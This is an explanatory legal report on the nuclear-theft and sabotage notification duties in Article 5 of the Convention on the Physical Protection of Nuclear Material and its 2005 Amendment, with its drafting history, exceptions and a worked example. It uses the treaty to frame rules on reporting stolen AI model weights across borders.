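# The duty to inform other states of nuclear theft under CPPNM Article 5, and what it offers for stolen AI model weights

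## What is the CPPNM, and why is it compared with rules for AI?

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) is a treaty to protect civilian plutonium and uranium from theft. "Physical protection" means practical security measures such as guards, fences, alarms, staff checks and escorts for shipments. States that join the treaty, called parties, promise to protect nuclear material, punish people who steal it and help one another recover it. Governments adopted the treaty on 26 October 1979, and it came into force on 8 February 1987. They adopted an Amendment on 8 July 2005, which came into force on 8 May 2016. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, keeps the treaty's official records. According to the IAEA's question-and-answer page, *CPPNM and its Amendment*, the two are the only legally binding international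 commitments on the physical protection of civilian nuclear material and facilities.

Article 5 of the convention requires a state to inform other states it thinks are concerned when someone steals nuclear material or credibly threatens to. This duty is why the convention is compared with rules for AI, where a thief can steal a trained model by copying it.

### Why a theft in one country concerns others

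The amended *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) sorts nuclear material into three categories in Annex II. The category requiring the most protection starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Two kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a teacup. A thief could take it in one country and sell it in a second to someone who plans to use it in a third, so the government most able to notice the theft may not be the one most threatened by it.

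The material is also widely spread. Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear policy (2026) counts 438 working power reactors in 31 countries in December 2025, along with 228 working research reactors. Research reactors account for 20,665 spent fuel assemblies enriched above 20%, including 9,390 at 90% or more. Eastern Europe has over half of the total, but there are 433 in Africa and 107 in Latin America. Spent fuel is a poor target while it is still intensely radioactive, so these counts are a better guide to how widely the material is spread than to how much a thief could take. The survey treats enrichment plants, and the reprocessing plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, as the sites most attractive to terrorists who want a bomb, because their material could go directly into one. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) puts the world's stock, including weapons programmes, at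 hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium in 22 countries. That presumably refers to weapons-usable material, since more than 22 countries run reactors on uranium.

Nuclear material can pass through a country that has no reactors, and a thief can hide there without the government knowing. The IAEA uses roughly this argument to persuade such countries to join the CPPNM. It says membership gives them a basis for exchanging information and helping to investigate and prosecute offenders, and denies those offenders a safe haven.

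### What the parties take on

The most detailed obligations in the original text concern shipments between countries. Parties must ensure that nuclear material in international transport is protected at the level set in Annex I. For the most dangerous category, escorts must watch the material constantly and stay in close contact with forces that can respond to an attack. A party may not export nuclear material until it has assurances that the shipment will be protected at the required level.

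According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, states took the position during the negotiations that protecting nuclear material within their own borders was a national responsibility, and the original text sets no binding standard for it. The Amendment requires parties that accept it to run a protection regime for civilian nuclear material and facilities on their own soil.

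The original *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1980) also covers domestic material, although NTI's summary describes it as applying only in international transport. Article 2(2) extends the convention to civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport, except for Articles 3 and 4 and one paragraph of Article 5 about advice on transport security. The criminal provisions and the duty to inform other states of a theft therefore cover a break-in at a domestic store for every party, with or without the Amendment.

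Article 7 requires each party to make certain acts criminal under its own law, including theft, robbery, embezzlement and fraud involving nuclear material, demands for it by threat or force, and unlawful use or dispersal that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A party that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite that person or pass the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". Parties must also help one another with evidence for the trial.

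The treaty does not cover military material, including everything in the world's warheads, and it does not provide for inspections. Article 17 provides for arbitration or the International Court of Justice when parties disagree about what the convention requires, but a state may opt out when it joins. NTI names 17 states that have done so, including China, France and Russia. A government that neglected its duties would probably face little more than complaints from other governments.

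### What counts as nuclear material

Article 1(a), which is the same in substance in the original and the amended text, defines nuclear material as any of the following:

- plutonium, except plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238;
- uranium-233;
- uranium enriched in the isotope 235 or 233;
- uranium with its natural mixture of isotopes, other than in the form of ore or ore residue.

Anything that contains one or more of these also counts, so a fuel rod is nuclear material, just like the uranium inside it. The exception for plutonium-238 makes sense because the isotope is badly suited to weapons and gives off so much heat that engineers use it to power spacecraft. The exception for ore makes sense because a thief would need tons of it and an industrial plant to make weapons material.

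The definition of nuclear material does not include thorium, so Article 5 would not apply to a theft of fresh thorium. Thorium appears only in Annex II, in the entry for irradiated fuel. Thorium that has been in a reactor is covered because neutrons turn some of it into uranium-233, and the definition includes any material containing uranium-233.

The definition also leaves out the caesium and cobalt sources used in hospitals and factories, although someone could scatter those with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". Governments rely on an IAEA code of conduct for these sources. By August 2025, according to Hiroshima Prefecture, 153 countries had made a non-binding political commitment to follow it. Article 1(a) covers a short list of substances, and a laboratory can determine whether a seized sample is on it.

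### One treaty in two versions

The Amendment did not replace the convention. Under Article 20(2), it binds only the parties that ratify, accept or approve it, and it could not take effect until two thirds of all parties had done so, which took almost eleven years. Nicaragua and Uruguay ratified it on 8 April 2016, bringing the number to the required 102, and the Amendment came into force thirty days later. Fifty parties had not joined it by then, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*.

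The parties therefore have different obligations. Mongolia ratified the Amendment on 25 April 2025 and must follow the amended text. Iraq joined the convention in July 2014 but has not joined the Amendment, so it owes other parties only what the original text requires. The original text also governs dealings between Mongolia and Iraq, because under the ordinary law of treaties a state cannot hold another to terms the other never accepted. The original text will remain in force until every party has joined the Amendment. A state cannot join the Amendment without also joining the convention, but it can join both with a single document.

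The IAEA reported to the United Nations that the convention had 165 parties on 15 May 2025, of which 138 had also joined the Amendment. The other 27 had joined only the original text. A year later, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, still listed 138 parties, with Mongolia the most recent. The 138 include Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which is not a state. NTI's page lists 163 states plus Euratom as parties to the convention, one fewer than the IAEA's total. The IAEA's figure is preferable because governments deposit their papers with the agency.

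The 27 probably matter less than one might expect from their number. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, lists the parties in *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* and marks the 30 that have a working nuclear power plant. Of the 31 countries counted in the Hiroshima survey, only Iran is missing from the NEA's list. North Korea, which enriches uranium but has no commercial power plant, is not on the list either.

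The count of 138 overstates the treaty's reach in another way. Azerbaijan declared on joining the Amendment that it would not apply the convention or the Amendment to Armenia, and Armenia responded with a similar declaration about Azerbaijan. Canada and Israel do not accept that Palestine, which is among the 138, is a party. Syria stated on joining that its accession implied no involvement with Israel. These exceptions are a problem for a treaty that includes a duty to pass on warnings, because governments on bad terms are the least likely to tell each other anything informally.

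### The IAEA as depositary

The IAEA is the CPPNM's depositary, which means that its Director General keeps the original treaty in its six languages, receives each state's ratification, and notifies all states of new parties, reservations and withdrawals. The Director General also convenes conferences to review the treaty. The first on the amended convention met in Vienna in spring 2022 and found the text adequate. According to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025), a second is due there in April 2027.

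Each party must send the depositary the laws it uses to carry out the convention, and the IAEA shares them through a password-protected website. The site also lists the points of contact, which are the national offices that deal with other parties on convention matters. When a party prosecutes someone for a nuclear theft, it must report the outcome to the depositary, who informs all states. The party does not have to report if the offence involved domestic material and both the suspect and the material stayed in the country.

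The IAEA does not supervise the parties in any of this, but it can remind them. In September 2024 its General Conference, the yearly meeting of member states, reminded all parties to send in their laws "without further delay". NTI recorded that Oman, which accepted the Amendment in June 2022, had not yet sent in its laws by February 2025. Representatives of 59 parties attended the annual meeting for parties in November 2024, by the IAEA's count. Sending a copy of a statute to Vienna is about the easiest duty in the convention, so the reminder is a modest reason to doubt that parties carry out the harder ones promptly.

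### Model weights, and the question they share with plutonium

A trained AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job well. The developer stores the weights as files and loads them onto computers to run the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can also run the model, without the limits the developer places on its customers. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them secret. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of model weights that their developer has not released. A copy can reach another country within hours, while the original stays where it was.

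The CPPNM does not apply to the theft of model weights, because Article 1(a) does not cover computer files. The comparison is useful because, with both plutonium and model weights, rules are needed on whom abroad a government must tell when they are stolen in its country. If a model can help its user break into computer networks, for instance, a thief who copies it in one country can do harm in any other, and the government of the country where the theft took place is likely to hear of it before the governments whose citizens are at risk.

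## What must a state do when nuclear material is stolen?

Under Article 5(2)(a) of the amended convention, a party that learns of a theft must take "appropriate steps" to inform the other states that appear to it to be concerned "as soon as possible". It must also inform the IAEA and other relevant international organisations "where appropriate". These phrases come from the consolidated text in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005). The party itself decides which other states seem concerned, and it may decide that the IAEA does not need to know. People often overstate this duty as a rule that a state must always tell every affected state and the IAEA.

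The negotiators chose this loose wording. The United States prepared the first draft, dated August 1977. It required a party that knew, or had reason to know, of a loss or theft to "immediately notify other concerned States". The IAEA's negotiating record, also titled *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, contains a November 1977 version in which a working group had softened "immediately" to "as soon as possible", "notify" to "take appropriate steps to inform", and the description of the recipients to states "which appear to it to be concerned". All three phrases are still in the amended text.

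### What sets off the duty

The duty begins with theft, robbery or "other unlawful taking" of nuclear material, or with a credible threat of one of these. The convention defines none of these terms. Theft and robbery are familiar from criminal law, and the broader phrase presumably covers cases that fit neither. An employee who walks out with plutonium that was in his care has taken it unlawfully, even if a court would call the crime embezzlement. Fraud is slightly harder. If a plant hands material to someone with forged papers, a government could argue that nobody "took" anything, since Article 7 lists fraud separately from theft. But it would be odd for the negotiators to require every party to make fraud a crime and then exempt it from the duty to inform other states.

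The threat must be to take material, and it must be credible, so a government need not pass on every anonymous telephone call. Delegates considered the word "significant" in 1977 but had replaced it with "credible" by April 1978. Someone who claims to have plutonium already and threatens to use it is not threatening theft, but a believable claim is evidence that a theft has happened, and the duty applies for that reason.

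A larger gap concerns material that is missing with no sign of theft. Operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Law Institute* (2022), a collection of essays on nuclear law, describes these accounts as a way to deter and detect theft. But when the accounts do not balance, the cause may be a measuring error, residue in the pipes or a clerical mistake. The American draft covered "loss" as well as theft, but the working group removed the word in November 1977. In October 1979 the drafting committee proposed bracketed words that would have extended the paragraph to missing material. It thought this consistent with the article's purpose but left the decision to the full meeting, and the final text omits the words. A government that finds a shortfall can therefore call it unexplained and inform nobody without breaching the letter of Article 5(2)(a).

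The Amendment closes part of this gap. Article 2A(1)(b) requires a party to take rapid and comprehensive measures to locate and, where appropriate, recover "missing or stolen" material. When the material is outside its territory, the party must act in accordance with Article 5. A government must therefore contact its neighbours even if it cannot yet prove a theft, but only once it has reason to think that the material is abroad. A government that does not know where the material is must search for it at home, and Article 2A does not require it to warn anyone else in the meantime, even though its neighbours would probably most want a warning then.

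The duty also applies to "a State Party", which is not limited to the state where the theft took place. If customs officers find plutonium in a lorry, their government has learned of a theft somewhere and should inform the states that appear to be concerned, including the likely country of origin.

Some governments did not want the duty to cover domestic stores as well as shipments. In February 1979, Belgium proposed adding the words "in international transport" to Article 5(2), which would have excluded most places where nuclear material is kept, but the final text has no such limit. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material 1979*, a legal commentary for Commonwealth governments, Pakistan did not in 2002 consider itself bound by the provision that extends the original convention to domestic material. Seventeen parties had objected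 to this reservation. The Amendment replaced that provision, so it is unclear how much the reservation still matters between parties to the amended text.

### Which governments must hear, and how soon

"Appropriate steps to inform" is a duty to make a reasonable effort. A government that sends a clear message through a working channel has met this duty, even if the recipient reads it late. The convention is stricter about reporting arrests than thefts. Under Article 9, a party that detains a suspect must notify the states with jurisdiction over the crime "without delay", rather than just take "appropriate steps" to do so.

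"As soon as possible" leaves time to check the facts, but probably not to wait for an investigation to end. A credible threat triggers the duty before anyone has stolen anything, so a government should not need proof beyond doubt that a theft has happened. The text does not state when the time to inform others starts to run. The American draft included the words "has reason to know", but the final text does not, so a government that failed to notice an obvious theft for a month would have a better defence under the final wording than under the draft.

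The phrase "which appear to it to be concerned" lets the informing state choose which states to tell. The obvious candidates are its neighbours, the state that owns the material, states on the thief's likely route, and any state the thief has threatened. They do not have to be parties to the convention. International law requires states to carry out treaties in good faith, so a government could not treat a neighbour as unconcerned while its own police were chasing the thieves towards that neighbour's border. In less clear cases, another state would find it difficult to prove that the government had misjudged who was concerned.

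The comma after "other States" in the final text is a poor basis for a duty as large as informing every other state. Read literally, it would create that duty by making the phrase that follows describe all other states. But the comma is absent from the draft of November 1977, present in April 1978, absent again in February 1979 and back in the final version.

The IAEA comes last in the sentence, and the convention doesn't say when informing it is appropriate. *Nuclear Law Institute* describes the agency's role in co-operation under the original convention as primarily "a conduit of information", which fits the wording fairly well. A government might use the IAEA to reach many states at once, or states with which it has no working relations, but it can also inform its neighbour directly, without involving the agency.

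### Does another state have to ask first?

Under the general duty that opens Article 5(2), when someone steals nuclear material or credibly threatens to, parties must help recover and protect it "to the maximum feasible extent" for "any State that so requests". The duty to inform comes next, introduced by the words "In particular", which raises the question of whether a state must inform states that have not made a request.

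The grammar of Article 5 favours a government that wants to keep a theft quiet. "In particular" normally introduces examples of whatever came before it. If informing other states is an example of helping a state that has requested help, there is no duty to inform until a request arrives. The 2005 Amendment gives this argument some further support, because its negotiators kept the request condition in the paragraph on theft but did not include one in the opening of the new paragraph on sabotage.

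The case for a duty that applies without a request seems stronger, because a state cannot ask about a theft it has not heard of. If the duty depended on a request, it would mainly benefit states that already knew, and the words "as soon as possible" would have little purpose. The informing government would also not need to judge which states appear to be concerned, since those states would have identified themselves by asking. Article 5(2)(b)(ii) also requires parties to "render assistance, if requested", and the words "if requested" would be redundant if the paragraph's opening sentence already made everything below it conditional on a request.

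The sequence of drafts in *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* points the same way:

- In November 1977 the opening sentence required parties to "assist one another" and had no request condition. The duty to inform already had nearly its present wording.
- In February 1979 the negotiators extended help to outsiders. Parties would assist one another "and assist any other State that so requests".
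- In October 1979 the drafting committee had parties giving help "to one another and to any other State that so requests".
- The final text shortened this to "any State that so requests".

Until the last drafting step, the condition that a state request help most naturally applied only to states outside the treaty. Parties owed one another help whether or not they asked. When the delegates discussed a proposal for this sentence on 18 October 1979, one explanation was that it was not meant to limit which states could receive help on request. The negotiators seem to have been concerned with who could ask for help, and it is hard to believe that they shortened the sentence to turn a duty to warn other states into a duty to inform them only when asked.

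Lawyers treat drafting history as a secondary aid, used mainly when the text is unclear. The drafts of this sentence are fairly easy to follow, though the Commonwealth Secretariat cautions that the published record "does not provide a clear guide to the interpretation of the Convention", which may well be true of the convention as a whole. The Secretariat's one-line description of Articles 5 and 6 lists notifications separately from co-operation. A government that stayed silent because nobody had asked would have a weak but not absurd legal case.

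### What follows the first message

Article 5(2)(b) then requires the parties concerned to exchange information, "as appropriate", with each other, the IAEA and other relevant international organisations. The aim may be to protect threatened material, recover stolen material or verify the integrity of a shipping container. To check a container, a port authority might compare the number on its seal with the number the exporter recorded. The initial warning can go to any state, but the duty to exchange information with other states covers only parties.

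Those parties must also co-ordinate their efforts through diplomatic or other agreed channels and help if another asks. The American draft would also have required parties to offer help and to accept it. Several delegates questioned these clauses in November 1977, partly because they feared abuse, and the final text contains neither requirement. A government that has lost plutonium can therefore refuse a foreign search team, even one from the country the thieves are heading for.

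Finally, the parties must ensure the return of recovered material. The word "recovered" is missing from the 1979 wording, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, so the original text literally required states to ensure the return of material that thieves might still have. Neither version names a recipient, although successive drafts had named "the State or persons suffering the loss", then "the owner State", then the state from which the material was taken. The convention also does not settle who bears the costs and risks of a return, although this was suggested during the debate in 1977. The last sentence of Article 5(2) leaves the means of co-operation to the parties concerned, so if one country's plutonium disappears from a factory in a second country and turns up in a third, the three governments must work out the details themselves.

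### What a government may hold back

The first sentence of Article 5(2) requires parties to co-operate "in accordance with their national law". They thus agreed to a duty that gives way to national law, at least to some extent, although a state ordinarily cannot use its own law to excuse breaching a treaty. The Commonwealth Secretariat says the convention's co-operation requirements are inevitably subject to domestic law and procedure, and to what is practicable.

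Under a more specific exception in Article 6(2), a party does not have to provide information that its national law forbids it to communicate, or information that would jeopardise "the security of the State concerned" or the physical protection of nuclear material. Delegates added the reference to state security on 19 October 1979, one week before they adopted the convention.

The exception for physical protection is easy to defend, because a government should not have to circulate details of a security weakness before repairing it. The exception for state security is broader, but it still has limits. It excuses a party only from providing particular information, and disclosing the bare fact of a theft will rarely endanger the state more than the theft itself has. The test is also objective, because the information must be such that it "would jeopardize" security, whereas Article 5(2)(a)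 requires only that a state appear to the informing government to be concerned. An arbitrator could therefore, in principle, reject a government's claim that a warning would have endangered it.

National law is the weakest point in the duty to inform. If a country's secrecy law forbids officials to disclose any loss of plutonium, Article 6(2) appears to excuse that country from informing anyone. It is reasonable to reply that a state which joins a treaty in good faith should not keep a law that cancels one of its main duties. But that argument depends on a general principle, because the convention does not specify any minimum information that national law must allow a government to disclose.

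Article 6(1) requires a party that receives information in confidence under the convention to protect it. Under the amended text, the party may pass the information to third parties only with the sender's consent. This should make governments more willing to share embarrassing details, but it can also block a warning. Suppose one government tells a neighbour in confidence about a theft, and the neighbour realises that the thieves are heading for a third country. Article 5(2)(a) appears to require the neighbour to warn the third country, but Article 6(1) forbids it to do so without the sender's consent. The convention does not state which rule prevails. The sensible course is to ask for consent at once. A government that refused would then have to explain why it had not warned the third country itself.

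### Military material

Article 2(5) excludes material "used or retained for military purposes" from the amended convention, along with any nuclear facility that holds it. A theft of any size from a weapons programme therefore creates no duty under Article 5. The exclusion covers more than material for warheads. When a delegate asked in November 1977 whether "military purposes" included fuel for nuclear submarines, the delegate was told that the draft excluded general military applications as well as explosives.

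At least one delegate objected in 1977 to leaving the theft of military material outside the convention, and India argued in October 1979 that the convention should cover military material too. The Commonwealth Secretariat explains the exclusion by saying that such material "is - or at least should be - already subject to strict regulation". That is a reason to let the armed forces guard weapons material, but a much weaker reason not to tell other states when it is stolen, because stolen plutonium is no less dangerous to a neighbouring state if it came from an army.

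If a site stores civilian and military plutonium together, the amended text excludes the site as a facility. Article 5 probably still applies to a theft of the civilian plutonium, because that material is "used for peaceful purposes". Article 2(4)(b) also excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, where the law of war governs them. The convention would therefore not cover an invading army's seizure of a civilian store, but it would cover a later theft by a looter.

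### What the article leaves out

Article 5 sets no deadline in hours or days, and it does not list what a notice must contain. By contrast, the convention's Annex I requires advance notification of a routine shipment of more than 500 kilograms of natural uranium to specify the mode of transport and the expected time of arrival. Article 5 would let a government report the theft of enough plutonium for a weapon in a single sentence.

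The duty to inform other states also has no minimum quantity. The convention uses the three categories in Annex II to set the level of protection during international transport, with Category I requiring the highest.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
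| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to at least 10% but under 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched above natural but under 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |
| Irradiated fuel made from natural or depleted uranium, thorium or low-enriched fuel | None | Any amount | None |

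Article 5 does not refer to this table. Ten grams of plutonium is too little for Category III, and Annex II recommends only "prudent management practice" for such amounts, but stealing it is still theft of nuclear material. Article 2A(4) allows a state to leave material out of its national protection regime if the quantity and the danger are small, but that exemption applies only to Article 2A. Article 5 takes the seriousness of a theft into account only by letting the reporting government judge which other states "appear to it to be concerned". In practice, a government would probably conclude that the loss of a few grams from a university laboratory concerned no other state.

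The convention also sets no penalty for failing to report a theft. Article 7 requires parties to punish thieves, but no article requires them to punish an official who fails to warn a neighbour. A state that should have received a warning can complain under Article 17 if neither side has opted out. The two governments must first try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. If one of them then requests arbitration, they have six months to agree on how to organise it before either can ask an outside official to appoint the arbitrators. Arbitration might settle a dispute over a late warning, but it would not help anyone find the material.

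### An example: three kilograms of plutonium near a border

Suppose country A has a civilian fuel factory 20 kilometres from its border with country B. The factory holds a sealed can containing 3 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, which belongs to a power company in country C. All three countries are parties to the amended convention. At six in the morning, staff open the vault and find the can missing.

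Three kilograms of plutonium is a Category I quantity, so the can should have been heavily guarded, but the category does not determine whether A must warn anyone. At six o'clock the can is missing, and nobody knows whether it has been stolen. Article 2A requires A to start searching at once. The duty to warn in Article 5(2)(a) does not yet clearly apply, because someone may have put the can in the wrong vault. A would be wise to telephone B anyway because the border is so close, but B could not easily show that A was obliged to call.

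At eight o'clock the staff find camera footage of a colleague carrying the can to his car. This is an unlawful taking, so A must now inform the states that appear to it to be concerned. B is clearly concerned because the car could have crossed the border within half an hour. C is concerned because its company owns the plutonium and can help to identify it. If the police learn that the man has booked a flight to country D, then D is also concerned, whether or not it has joined the convention. The convention does not define "as soon as possible", but here it can hardly mean later than that morning. A should not wait to learn the man's motive or exact route.

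Article 5 lets A decide whether to inform the IAEA. Not telling the agency about a theft this large would be hard to justify, and A may have to report the loss anyway under its separate safeguards agreement with the agency, under which it accounts for its nuclear material.

A should tell B what B's border guards need to know: that the can was stolen and when, what it looks like, and what the man and his car look like. A should also warn them not to open the can. This list is an inference from the article's purpose, because the text requires no particular details. A may withhold the layout of the vault, the guards' schedule and how the man avoided the alarms, since any of these could help another thief. If A's law classifies the exact weight of its plutonium, A may withhold that too, but it can still tell B that the can holds plutonium unless its law forbids even that.

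If B's police stop the car, B must notify A of the arrest without delay and ensure the plutonium is returned. A and B would have to agree on who pays for the armed convoy, and C might want a say in whether the plutonium goes back to the same factory. If the plutonium had come from A's weapons programme instead, the convention would not have required A to warn B, even with the car already heading for the border.

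## What did the 2005 Amendment change, and what does it require after sabotage?

The 2005 Amendment barely changed the 1979 duty to inform other states of a theft. Its main addition to Article 5 is a new paragraph 3 on sabotage, which the original article did not cover. That paragraph binds only the parties that have joined the Amendment.

### Article 5 in 1979 and in 2005

| Subject | 1979 text | 2005 text |
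|---|---|---|
| Contact office | A "central authority and point of contact" responsible for protecting material and co-ordinating recovery | A "point of contact" for any matter under the convention |
| States to inform of a theft | Those that appear to the informing state to be concerned | The same |
| Organisations to inform of a theft | "International organizations", where appropriate | The IAEA and other relevant international organisations, where appropriate |
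| Material to return | Material "stolen or missing" | "Recovered" material that was stolen or missing |
| Sabotage | No rule | New paragraph 3 |
| Advice on protecting international shipments | Parties must consult, as appropriate | The same, with the IAEA named |
| Advice on protecting domestic material and facilities | No rule | Parties may consult |

Naming the IAEA in the theft duty made little difference. The earlier wording, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CPPNM and Amendment*, referred only to "international organizations", which already included the IAEA. The Amendment also kept the words "where appropriate", so a government that does not inform the agency has much the same defence as before, although it can no longer argue that the IAEA is the wrong organisation.

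The change to the contact office was arguably a step backwards. Under the 1979 text, the office had to be responsible for protecting nuclear material and for co-ordinating the response if someone took, used or altered it without authority, so a foreign official who telephoned would, at least on paper, reach people who could organise a search. Under the amended text, a government may name a foreign ministry office whose staff have to pass the call on. Article 2A requires each party to have a competent authority for its laws on physical protection, but the party need not tell other states which body that is. One advantage of the new wording is that a single contact can deal with everything under the convention, including sabotage and extradition.

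The Amendment also placed the words "in doing so" before the duty to exchange further information about a theft. A government that had warned nobody might now argue that this duty never arose. The argument is weak, because it would let a state escape one duty by breaching another, but the 1979 wording gave no basis for it.

### Did the original convention cover only transport?

People often describe the original convention as a treaty about international transport. According to the IAEA's record of the 2005 conference, even S. McIntosh of Australia, who chaired the main committee, described the convention as applying to material "while in international nuclear transport". The Philippines welcomed the Amendment for extending the convention beyond material in transit.

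That description fits Article 2(1) of the 1979 text but leaves out Article 2(2), which has applied the theft duty to factories and laboratories since the convention came into force.

The common description is right only about security standards. D. Waller, who opened the conference for the IAEA, was more careful than McIntosh. He said the convention did not cover "the physical protection" of domestic material, which is narrower than saying it did not cover domestic material at all.

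The amended Article 2(1) merges the two older paragraphs and keeps their exceptions for the rules on international shipments. The Amendment therefore brought no new material under the duty to inform other states of theft.

### What counts as sabotage

Article 1(e) defines sabotage as a deliberate act against a nuclear facility or nuclear material that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. The act does not have to succeed, so a bomb that damages a reactor's cooling system is sabotage even if engineers prevent any release.

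The draft before the conference referred to danger to "personnel, the public and the environment". The drafting committee changed "and" to "or", and Poland asked why. The chairman replied that either word would cover danger to each of them, and that "or" was easier to translate. The change was still worthwhile, because under the old wording a government could have argued that an attack endangering only the plant's workers did not count.

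A building that contains nuclear material is a "nuclear facility" only if damage to it could release significant amounts of radiation or radioactive material. The theft duty has no such threshold. An American delegate described the facility threshold as built in, and McIntosh said it would be excessive to require physical protection for a few milligrams of uranium in a tracer solution.

### Warning another state of a threat

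Article 5(3)(a) applies when a party knows of a credible threat to sabotage nuclear material or a nuclear facility in another state. The party "shall decide on appropriate steps" to inform that state as soon as possible, with the aim of preventing the sabotage. It must also inform the IAEA and other relevant organisations where appropriate.

The threatened state does not have to be a party to the convention or ask for the warning. If the intelligence service of a party to the Amendment heard of a plot against a research reactor in Iraq, which has joined only the original convention, that party would have to warn Iraq. Iraq would have difficulty enforcing this duty, however, because the original text governs dealings between the two states.

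The duty does not require a state to warn the threatened state's neighbours, or to tell anyone about a threat to its own facilities. Suppose police in country A learn of a plan to blow up a reactor in A, 20 kilometres from the border with country B. Article 5(3)(a) does not require A to warn B, because the reactor is not "in another State". The duty to inform others after sabotage does not apply either, because nobody has attacked the reactor yet. If the police had instead learned of a credible plan to steal fuel from the site, A would have had to inform B under the theft duty. This is odd, since B probably has more to fear from an explosion than from a theft.

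### Informing other states after an attack

Article 5(3)(b) applies after sabotage of nuclear material or a nuclear facility in a party's territory. If the party thinks other states are likely to be "radiologically affected", it must take appropriate steps to inform them as soon as possible. The aim is to limit the harm from radiation, for example by giving a neighbour time to keep people indoors or stop farmers from selling contaminated milk.

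This is much narrower than a duty to report every act of sabotage. If attackers destroy equipment at a fuel plant and the government expects any contamination to stay on the site, it need not inform anyone under this provision. A country with a plant of the same design might badly want to know how the attackers got in, but it need not be told because radiation is unlikely to affect it.

The duty is "without prejudice" to the state's other international obligations, so a state cannot use Article 5(3)(b) to avoid a stricter rule elsewhere. For example, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires its parties to report accidents that may send significant radiation across a border.

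Under Article 5(3)(c), a party may also ask others for help with a threat or after an attack. Each party asked must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, and tell the requesting state. It does not have to agree to help, whereas the theft paragraph requires the parties concerned to "render assistance, if requested".

### Which of the duties is strongest?

The duty to inform other states after theft is the strongest, followed by the duty to inform them after sabotage, and then the duty to warn another state of a threat.

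| Duty | What the state must do | What the state judges for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, Article 5(2)(a) | "Take appropriate steps to inform" | Which states "appear to it to be concerned" |
| After sabotage, Article 5(3)(b) | "Take appropriate steps to inform" | Whether, "in its view", radiation is likely to affect other states |
| Threat of sabotage elsewhere, Article 5(3)(a) | "Decide on appropriate steps" to inform | Which steps are appropriate |

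The duty to inform other states applies to both theft and sabotage, but the conditions differ. After a theft, the government mainly has discretion over whom to inform. After sabotage, it also judges whether radiation is likely to reach anyone abroad, and if it thinks not, it has no duty to inform. "Likely" is a high threshold, so a government that put the chance of contamination abroad at one in ten could say that the condition was not met.

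The weaker wording may matter less in practice, because a government that hides sabotage with serious effects abroad is more likely to be found out than one that hides a theft. A neighbouring state can detect a large radioactive release with its own instruments, but it has no comparable way to detect that a can of plutonium has disappeared from a foreign vault.

The threat duty is weak mostly because of the verb "decide". On a literal reading, a government complies once it has chosen its steps, even if it never carries them out. Arguably, a decision to stay silent would not comply, because the steps must be ones "to inform that State". A government acting in good faith would also do what it had decided to do. But the drafters wrote "take appropriate steps" in the next sub-paragraph, so they seem to have chosen the different verb deliberately. They probably wanted to leave room for governments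 that learn of plots from secret sources.

The threat duty is stronger than the others in one respect. It identifies the recipient, so a government cannot claim that the state where the target stands does not count as concerned. This does not change the ranking, because knowing whom to inform is of limited use if the government may not have to inform them.

All the duties depend to some extent on national law, and the exceptions for secret information in Article 6(2) apply to each of them. The sabotage paragraph, unlike the theft paragraph, also begins by saying that co-operation must be consistent with a state's "relevant obligations under international law". Suppose country C tells country A about a plot against a reactor in country B, under an agreement that forbids A to pass the information on. A might argue that its promise to C prevents it from warning B, although the paragraph also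 requires co-operation "to the maximum feasible extent".

### Who proposed the sabotage paragraph

Austria and 24 other states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Ukraine, proposed the paragraph. The IAEA sent their draft to all parties on 5 July 2004. The sponsors drew on the work of a group of legal and technical experts chaired by Denis Flory of France. The group met six times between December 2001 and March 2003, and about 50 parties sent representatives to each meeting. It is unclear which government first suggested the wording on sabotage.

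The amendment process began before the attacks of 11 September 2001, although NTI traces it to security concerns that followed them. The IAEA's Director General convened a first group of experts in 1999, and in May 2001 the group recommended drafting an amendment. The attacks probably helped persuade governments that had doubted the need for one. France told the 2005 conference that not everyone had been convinced in 1999, and that the terrorist threat had "changed things".

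The first group also ruled out several ideas that would have made the convention more demanding. According to France's statement, the group recommended against:

- applying the amended convention to military material and activities;
- requiring parties to report regularly on how they carried out the convention;
- having other states review a party's physical protection;
- making the IAEA's detailed security recommendations legally binding.

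France defended these exclusions partly by arguing that security measures are highly confidential. That is a fair reason not to circulate details of a plant's defences, but a weaker one for rejecting all regular reporting, because a government could state how many notices it had sent without revealing anything about its guards or alarms. There is no sign that the group considered a report limited to such numbers.

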